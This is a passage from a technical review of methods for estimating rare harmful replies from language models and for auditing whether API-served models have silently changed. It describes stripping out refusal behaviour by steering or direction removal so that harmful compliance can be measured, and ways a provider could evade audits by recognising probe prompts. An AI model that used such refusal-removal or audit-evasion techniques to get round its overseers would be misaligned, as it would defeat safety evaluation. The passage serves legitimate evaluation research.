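where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the probability of the answer without reasoning, which can be quite different.

A model might classify a request as malicious in nine out of ten reasoning texts and then comply with probability 0.001. In the tenth, it might classify the user as a researcher and comply with probability 0.6. The overall probability of compliance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6%. An evaluator who samples one reasoning text and scores compliance after it will get either 0.1% or 60%. Averaging the log-probabilities over many reasoning texts gives −6.27, which corresponds to 0.19%, about thirty times too low. The correct log-probability is the logarithm of the average probability.

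Log-probabilities also save less work here than they do for a one-token answer. In this example, recording whether each sampled reply complies gives a variance of 0.057 per sample, and using the probability of compliance after each sampled reasoning text instead lowers it to 0.032. The remaining variance comes from differences between the reasoning texts, and only taking more samples can reduce its effect on the estimate. If the reasoning always determined the answer, using probabilities would not reduce the variance at all.

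The most probable reasoning text may not lead to the most probable answer because, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes, many different texts may lead to the same answer. For example, if one text with probability 0.05 leads to "12" and 900 texts with probability 0.001 each lead to "15", the most probable text leads to "12", even though the texts leading to "15" have a total probability of 0.9.

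*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) applies the same sum to unfinished reasoning, which gives a distribution over final answers at each step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated such probabilities, mostly on mathematics problems, by generating 50 continuations from every step. When a model ended with a wrong answer, that answer had rarely been the likely one from the start, so a measurement before the reasoning would seldom have predicted the error. The reasoning model moved towards wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly.

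### Importance sampling

For ordinary text, these sums have far too many terms to compute, so evaluators estimate them. Sampling from the model itself is too slow for rare behaviours. Importance sampling draws replies from another model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities.

Let p be the target model and q the other one, the proposal model. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(y) changes nothing:

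Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore draw n replies from q and compute

estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] h(yᵢ).

The fraction p/q, called the likelihood ratio, is the weight given to each reply. If the proposal model produces a reply a thousand times as often as the target model does, that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. To compute the ratio, the evaluator needs the reply's log-probability under both models as well as its text. The evaluator subtracts the proposal model's log-probability from the target model's and takes the exponential.

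Suppose the target model complies with a request once in 10,000 replies, the proposal model complies half the time, and the relative probabilities of the different compliant replies are the same in both models. Each compliant reply then has a ratio of 0.0002. Of 1,000 replies from the proposal model, about 500 comply, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Plain sampling would need about ten million replies to be as precise.

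In practice the proportions differ. A difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 22,000. One or two replies can then dominate the estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs, but a typical run comes out too low and an occasional one far too high. If the proposal model rarely writes some important kind of harmful reply, a typical run will not reveal the gap. If it can never write such a reply, for instance because of a tail cut-off, the estimate is too low however many samples the evaluator takes.

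### Rare tokens in tiny models

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling in October 2024 on a simpler problem. Their models always produced the most probable token, so only the input was random, and the likelihood ratio compared the probabilities of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would produce a given token. They used the logits to search for inputs that made the token more probable.

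The models had one, two or four layers. The researchers chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with 4.3 billion samples. They then allowed each method about 65,000 samples. Plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero with that budget, so the baseline was the best constant guess. On the four-layer model, the better of two importance sampling methods had a root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale equivalent to a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the constant guess.

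Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), had an error of about a factor of 9. It splits the model's last internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into over four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent. Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible but estimating the probability of that hash is easy.

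Even these errors are optimistic. Some estimates were exactly zero, which the error measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator wouldn't know those probabilities in practice. Using a measure that accepts zeros, they found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. QLD tends to overestimate, which is an advantage if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. When the two are about equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches through internal states in stages, usually did better. *SCARCE* (2026) adds that the 2024 form of importance sampling needs new tuning for every behaviour.

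### Harmful replies to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful reply to a given request. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five open models, without jailbreaks, and had a judge model rate the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
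| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Like leak@k, the last column is based on the worst of many samples, so it is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe.

The proposal model for importance sampling was the target model with its refusals weakened by activation steering. The steering used the average difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, and partly removed that component from its states as it wrote. Stronger steering produces harmful replies more often, but it also produces more replies that the target model would hardly ever write, so the importance-sampling ratios vary more.

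Two adjustments keep the proposal model close to the target model. The first mixes some of the target's distribution into the proposal's at each token. The second uses the proposal model to generate only the opening of the reply and the target model to generate the rest. After the opening, each token has the same probability on both sides of the ratio, so these probabilities cancel. The second adjustment should suit refusals well, since refusal training mainly changes the opening of a reply. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

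They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Its estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with plain sampling's estimates from 10,000. But this check is weak for the rarest behaviours, because one harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with true probabilities from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a more than 200-fold range. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful reply, so it can't show how often the method overestimates their risk.

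A precise estimate for one prompt may also be little help in predicting what happens after release. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of giving a harmful reply when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 0.15% probability when asked about ways to "belittle" someone. For Llama-3.1-8B, 100 samples included a harmful reply to 11% of requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk for many prompts. If a share F of them has a risk below some level, and n new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ.

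The method requires access to the model's weights for steering. In principle it extends to reasoning models, using a ratio that covers both the reasoning and the answer, but Angell and colleagues didn't test this. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the ratios would probably vary much more.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid likelihood ratios by mixing the logits of two models:

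z_mixed = α z_original + (1 − α) z_unsafe.

The original model was Qwen 3 4B, and the unsafe model was the same model with its refusal direction removed. When α is low, the mixed model complies often enough to measure with few samples. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises, so the researchers fit a line and extend it to α = 1, which is the original model. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 3.2% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.7, the line predicts about 0.03% for the original model. Logit-difference amplification corresponds to continuing past the original model, to α above 1.

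The test used harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 samples. The task was to identify which of these it complied with at least once in 100,000 samples. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, though the version of importance sampling tested used the unsafe model directly as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

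The researchers measured success by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates. If every estimate were ten times too high, the score would not change, so AUROC doesn't measure the size of the errors. The method assumes that the line stays straight. In the example, if the rate fell twice as steeply beyond α = 0.7, the true value would be one in 100,000, about 30 times lower than the prediction. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and they tested only one model. An evaluator also needs a less safe version of the model under test.

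### Working in stages

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed weighted ensemble sampling, which pauses the model partway through its replies, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards the behaviour, drops some of the others, and adjusts the replies' weights. It needs neither a second model nor a likelihood ratio.

For example, if 2 of 100 unfinished replies look dangerous, they have a total weight of 0.02. The method can make 50 copies of these two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keep 50 replies to represent the other 98. If 5 of the 50 copies end in a harmful reply, and none of the other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping of the replies. A poor grouping makes it noisier, so the method helps only if the start of a reply helps predict how it will end. Liu and colleagues use the model's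 internal state to make this prediction. Because every reply comes from the original model, an evaluator who changes the definition of "harmful" can reuse the same samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in stages, but need only a model's replies. Like Wu and Hilton, they estimate a probability over prompts. They turn a random list of 200 numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small open model, and measure how long or repetitive the reply is. Out of 1,000 prompts they keep the worst 10%, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat the selection on the new set. Each selection multiplies the final estimate by 0.1.

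Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, needed three selections, after which 33.5% of prompts led to replies of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimate, based on 3,700 replies, is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit and no visible text came back.

The researchers compared the method with plain sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs was within plain sampling's 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so the figures don't show how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a graded measure like length. With a yes-or-no behaviour, researchers couldn't tell which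 of 1,000 harmless replies came closest to being harmful. The method assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, but the two commercial models ran with their default random sampling.

### When plain sampling is the better instrument

To estimate a probability p with a relative standard error of ε, plain sampling needs

n = (1 − p) / (p ε²)

replies. For an error of 20%, that is 225 replies if the behaviour occurs 10% of the time, about 2,500 if it occurs 1% of the time, and 2.5 million at one in 100,000. Plain sampling is therefore usually the better choice for behaviours that occur in more than about 1% of replies. Eshra and colleagues begin with 200 replies and stop there if at least 20 show the behaviour, which happened in 16 of their 40 tests on open models.

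Plain sampling is also better when the evaluator doesn't know what kind of failure to expect. A proposal model with weakened refusals helps find compliance with harmful requests, but it may be no more likely than the original to sabotage a user's code. The evaluator can check ordinary samples for both, and for anything else they think of later. Plain sampling also works for long reasoning, where likelihood ratios become unstable, and for models that return only text.

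Sometimes the upper limit from Scholten and colleagues' formula is enough. If none of 30,000 sampled replies is harmful, the limit is one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, assuming the judge misses no harmful replies. For much rarer behaviours, the other methods can save far more sampling, but their results also become harder to check, because a brute-force estimate of a one-in-a-million probability with a 20% error takes 25 million replies to a single prompt.

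## Detecting small changes in a model served through an API

Most people use large models through an API, sending text to an address called an endpoint and getting a reply from the provider's computers. The model's name may stay the same for months while the provider fine-tunes it, stores its weights in fewer bits to save money, edits its hidden system prompt or moves it to other hardware. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

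Users have good reasons to check whether an API is still serving the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that researchers need a stable model to repeat their experiments, and that a regulator may test a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it. Sending the same prompt every week and checking whether the log-probabilities are identical is not a reliable test, because they usually differ even when the model hasn't changed.

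### Why identical requests give different numbers

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

A language model computes very long sums at every layer. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The same batch gives the same numbers every time, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so identical requests can return different numbers. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the other requests can even affect which sub-networks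 those are.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City".

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical requests 50 times on several open models and four types of processor. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably. This difference comes from the softmax. If a token has probability p and its logit shifts by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.05 therefore changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.0125, but a probability of 0.001 by only 0.00005.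 The log-probability changes by about (1 − p)δ, which for the unlikely token is about 0.05. An auditor who tracks the log-probability of a rare answer therefore can't ignore this noise.

The number format also affects how much the probabilities vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top token's probability varied roughly 4 to 11 times as much in bf16 as in FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but rounds more finely.

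Providers can remove most of the noise by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the Feynman replies were identical. In a test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such a mode to SGLang, a program for serving models. With such a mode, an auditor could check for equality, provided that the hardware and software also stayed the same. Services often mix several types of processor, so most auditors need a statistical test.

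### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The auditor samples several replies to each of about 25 prompts from the old and new versions, or from an API and a copy of the model that the auditor runs. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

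distance = similarity within the old replies + similarity within the new replies − 2 × similarity between old and new,

where each term is an average over pairs. If two old replies share 20 tokens on average, two new replies also share 20, and an old and a new reply share 17, the distance is 6. If the model hasn't changed, the distance should be close to zero.

With ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would have been.

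Each audit cost less than a dollar, but auditing hundreds of endpoints every hour would be expensive.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, treats each log-probability as a noisy measurement and compares averages. It works as follows.

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
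2. The auditor repeats the request N times in each of the two periods to compare.
3. If a token appears in some lists but is missing from another, the auditor fills the gap with the lowest log-probability in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. For each token i, the auditor averages the log-probabilities within each period, giving a(i) for the first and b(i) for the second.
5. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all n tokens seen:

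S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|.

Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and average −0.52, −1.15 and −3.20 now. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, so S, their mean, is 0.09.

The auditor uses a permutation test to find out whether 0.09 is more than noise. If nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which lists came from which week. The auditor pools all 2N lists, splits them at random into two groups of N, recomputes S, and does this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the observed one. If 4 of 1,000 splits reach 0.09, the p-value is 0.004.

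With only three requests in each period, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, so the test needs more than that.

A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect changes in a chatbot because most changes to a model's weights affect its predictions on all kinds of text. Gao and colleagues, for instance, detected fine-tuning on computer code from continuations of Wikipedia articles. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point better than "x".

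### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a set of 290 altered models made up of 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps of one example each, either on all their weights or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices. The examples were ordinary conversations with GPT-4, so that the changes would be subtle. Other variants had random noise added to their weights, or had between 1/1,024 and all of their weights set to zero. To make the numerical noise realistic, the researchers batched the test prompts with other users' prompts.

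One study compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with a test for changes in accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC (95% interval) | Tokens per test (input; output) | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28; 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000; 9,900 | $332 |
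| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000; 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two tests overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Logprob tracking has a larger advantage on the smallest changes. If an AUROC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, it reliably detected the removal of 1 in 1,024 weights, while the algebra questions required the removal of 1 in 16 and model equality testing required the removal of half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

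### Changes that are hard to detect

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one ordinary step. The poor results therefore reflect how small these changes were, and don't necessarily mean that LoRA changes are inherently harder to detect. The benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, but developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so a real LoRA fine-tune would probably be easier to detect.

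Testing only the first token also misses some changes. A provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely at later positions, which would leave the first token unchanged. If a provider sends difficult questions to one model and easy ones to another, the prompt "x" tests only one of them.

A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the one-letter prompts and return stored answers. It could also refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. (OpenAI's own API had no such minimum.)

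### What happened on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They had no ground truth to check their results against, because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had really changed. The endpoints add up to 42.8 years of tracking, or about 375,000 hourly tests, so a p-value threshold of 0.05 would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms.

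They therefore compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also above 1.0, meaning that the average token's log-probability had moved by more than 1 nat. These thresholds exclude most noise, but they make the method much less sensitive than it was on TinyChange, so the study probably missed many small changes.

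It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. This is surprising, because anyone can download those models and might expect a provider to serve them as released. The difference is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but the rate of changes also varied by provider. OpenAI, Azure and xAI, which mainly serve closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 years of tracking (none in OpenAI's 6.9 years), while the other providers had 34 in 31.5 years.

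The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Many APIs don't return log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that an auditor can detect changes from output text alone, nearly as sensitively as with log-probabilities, by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost tied.

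Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a small change to the model raises one of their logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, and an auditor would need about 630,000 samples from each version to detect the difference reliably. A temperature of 0.001 scales the gap between the logits from 0.01 to 10, which raises the probability to 0.99995. The original model still picks each token half the time, but the changed model almost always picks the same one, so a few samples are enough.

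More generally, let p be the probability of the first token, T the temperature, and δ the change in the gap between the two logits. The change in p is about p(1 − p)δ/T, and the standard deviation of a single sample is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives the strength of the signal relative to the sampling noise:

p(1 − p) δ² / T².

When two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads by a gap of Δ, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/T), which is faster than T², so the signal disappears. At low temperatures, a prompt is therefore either extremely sensitive or useless. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

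Exact ties would almost never happen if computers had unlimited precision, but rounding creates them, as Felicio's tests in bf16 also showed. Numerical noise helps too, because it sometimes causes the model to output a token that is very slightly less probable than the top one. The same noise rules out exact comparison of log-probabilities.

The method, called B3IT, first sends one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts reveal both 75% of the time. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check samples five prompts three times each and measures the total variation between the new answers and the reference. Using several prompts reduces false alarms, because three samples from a prompt with two equally likely answers all agree a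 quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is only about one in 1,000.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Logprob tracking was slightly more accurate. The best competing text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

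The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company reported there that on January 29 it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

### Do auditors still need log-probabilities?

Detecting that a model has changed often doesn't require log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, whereas only 23% of the endpoints in their earlier survey returned log-probabilities. But the 131 endpoints were all fairly cheap, so the 78% figure may not apply to the most expensive models. Two of them hid the model's reasoning, so the first token could not be seen. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API, but none through Amazon's after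 almost 15,000 requests.

The price difference between logprob tracking and B3IT is smaller than it looks because the two prices cover different numbers of requests. The $0.14 for logprob tracking covers one request an hour, so an auditor needs ten hours to collect ten new samples. The $2.20 for B3IT covers 15 requests an hour, which is enough for a complete check every hour. At ten requests an hour, logprob tracking would cost about $1.40.

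One remaining advantage of log-probabilities is that they show how large a change is. Once a change makes the model always output the same one of two tied tokens, a much larger change can give the same result, so B3IT can't distinguish a single step of fine-tuning from a completely new model.

Log-probabilities would also become more useful if providers removed numerical noise, because an auditor could then detect any difference with one request. But B3IT would stop working at a temperature of zero, because an unchanged model would give the same answer every time and the search would find no border inputs. The auditor would have to search at a slightly higher temperature, if the API allows it.

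Auditors who can run the original model themselves can also compare its replies with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test that does this and is designed to avoid queries that a dishonest provider could recognise and treat differently.

### What an alarm means

Neither logprob tracking nor B3IT can identify what changed. New weights, a new system prompt and a new type of processor can all produce the same positive result, and a more sensitive test will detect a larger number of harmless changes. On one endpoint in the 2025 field study, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

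Some auditors want to ignore changes caused by system prompts, temperature or added documents. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, wanted to know whether companies that resell access to models secretly substitute cheaper ones. They tried model equality testing on models with these three conditions varied. It detected all 60 substitutions, but it also raised an alarm in 29 of 30 cases where the model had not been substituted. Those 29 were false alarms only for the purpose of identifying the model, because the test is designed to detect changes in the replies, and the replies had changed.

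Fang and colleagues' method asks obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and counts how often the suspect model answers differently. It caught all 60 substitutions without a false alarm, and flagged 7 of 28 resold endpoints. They say that explaining why these endpoints differed would require other evidence.

The type of change doesn't show whether it matters either. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although nobody had meant to change the model. The size of S doesn't show whether a change matters, since reinforcement learning can triple a model's accuracy while leaving most of its next-token distributions almost unchanged. To judge the effect of a change, an auditor has to test the behaviour itself and compare the results with those from before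 the alarm. The auditor needs to have the earlier results already, because the provider may no longer offer the old version.

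## What closed APIs hide from evaluators

Outside evaluators can use most methods based on log-probabilities only if the provider returns log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google return fewer for their newest models than they did for older ones.

### What providers return

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 models return log-probabilities only if the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists "none" as an option for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The two most capable models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, can't run without reasoning, so they don't return log-probabilities. They don't accept a temperature or top-p value either. This is a recent change. According to the October 2026 version of the guide, even the flagship model of the previous family, GPT-5.6, could run without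 reasoning.

Users have found further gaps in models that do return log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports that GPT-5.4 models returned the sampled token's log-probability but gave an error when asked for alternatives. In another undated thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got empty log-probability lists whenever the reply had to follow a fixed data format. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* contains a working request to the older GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

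Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced log-probabilities to users of Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. By August 2026, the newer models no longer returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash gave none when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that 3.X models omit them by design. Google's newer Interactions API also leaves them out. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary learned that Google had simplified this interface to return only the model's top answer.

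Some of these changes came without warning. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users report that requests to Gemini 2.5 models began to fail around 24 October, presumably in 2025, without any announcement they had seen. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 stopped working overnight. Access to Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently returned, since J_Kvt could use it later, but such an interruption leaves a gap in the data of anyone tracking a model over time.

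In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues counted how many endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. They sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints, got a reply from 710, and repeated the request to those 710 with log-probabilities switched on. Log-probabilities came back from 164 of them, or 23%. These included every available xAI model, with 8 log-probabilities per position. Fireworks and Azure returned 5, and the other providers returned 20. The examples the researchers name include several OpenAI models and many open-weight ones, but none from Anthropic. The 23% is a share of endpoints, and it may be far from the share of requests or models because one popular open model can have many endpoints.

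### What an evaluator can't see

Even an API that returns the top 20 log-probabilities per position omits nearly the whole vocabulary. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.002, the evaluator knows only that each missing token has a probability of at most 0.002. A missing token such as "Lyon" could have a probability of 0.001 or one in a billion, and an evaluation of unlearning needs to distinguish between the two.

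Evaluators used to be able to find the probability of a token too unlikely to appear in an API's list of top tokens. They did this with logit bias, a feature of some APIs that lets users add a number to a token's logit. Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001, and the evaluator adds 10 to its logit. This multiplies the token's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so its probability rises to 0.957 and it moves to the top of the list. If the returned log-probabilities include the bias, the evaluator can divide the odds by 22,000 to recover the original probability of 0.001. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias.

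Evaluators also usually can't score text that they supply. In September 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* listed a field for log-probabilities on text that the model writes, but none for text that the user sends. Google Cloud's format from June 2025 likewise covered only generated tokens. The evaluator therefore can't measure the probability of a forgotten answer unless the model happens to write it. Supplying the first words of the answer and reading the log-probabilities for the next token would help, but OpenAI treats any text in the assistant's role as an earlier reply, so the model would presumably start a new reply instead of continuing. Most experiments with forced openings are ruled out for the same reason.

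OpenAI's reference page also defines a separate format for refusals, which has no field for log-probabilities. When the API returns a refusal in this format, an evaluator can't measure how close the model came to complying.

Evaluators of reasoning models can't get the probabilities of either the reasoning or the answer. OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. GPT-6.1 Terra provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is turned off, so evaluators can't get them for answers the model gives after reasoning. Even if OpenAI returned log-probabilities for those answers, evaluators still couldn't use importance sampling, because the likelihood ratio also includes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

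To identify what a round of training changed, an evaluator must compare the model with the version from before that training. Customers of a closed API get only the finished model, so even access to all its logits would not allow this comparison. They can record the model's log-probabilities and compare them with later ones, as in logprob tracking, but this detects only changes made after release. Refusal training and most unlearning of pretraining data happen before release.

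### Which methods remain possible

The table compares methods by the access they need. "Full distributions" means the probability of every token at each position.

| Method | Access to the model under test | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, leak@k | Text | Nothing, or a retrained model for comparison |
| Model equality testing | Text | Earlier replies, or a copy of the model |
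| Border inputs | Text at a very low temperature | Earlier replies |
| Logprob tracking | The top 5 to 20 log-probabilities for one token | Earlier readings |
| Refusal-affirmation gap | The top log-probabilities for the first token | Nothing |
| Base rank | Greedy text | Full distributions from the base model |
| KL or JS divergence by position | Full distributions, or the top tokens and the total for the rest | The same from the base model |
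| Scoring a forgotten answer, truth ratio | Log-probabilities of supplied text | A retrained or never-taught model |
| Token swapping | Full distributions and control over every token | The same for the base model |
| Diff Mining | Full distributions on supplied text | The same from the base model |
| Logit-difference amplification | Full distributions at every step | The same from an earlier checkpoint |
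| Importance sampling over replies | Log-probabilities of supplied replies | A proposal model, often made by altering the original |
| Extrapolation from a less safe model | Full distributions at every step | A less safe version of the same model |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Internal states and control over unfinished replies | Nothing |
| Linear probes, logit lens | Internal states | A never-taught model |
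| Relearning test | Fine-tuning | A never-taught model |

A customer of GPT-6 Astra can use only the methods in the first two rows. Border inputs need a temperature close to zero, which the model doesn't accept, and a visible first token, which hidden reasoning prevents. On GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off, logprob tracking and the refusal gap may also work, depending on how many alternative tokens the API returns.

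Computing base rank requires little information from the changed model, so an evaluator could do it for a closed model that a company has built on an open one, using the open model as the base. But models that a company has trained from scratch usually have no public base model to use.

### What sampling costs instead

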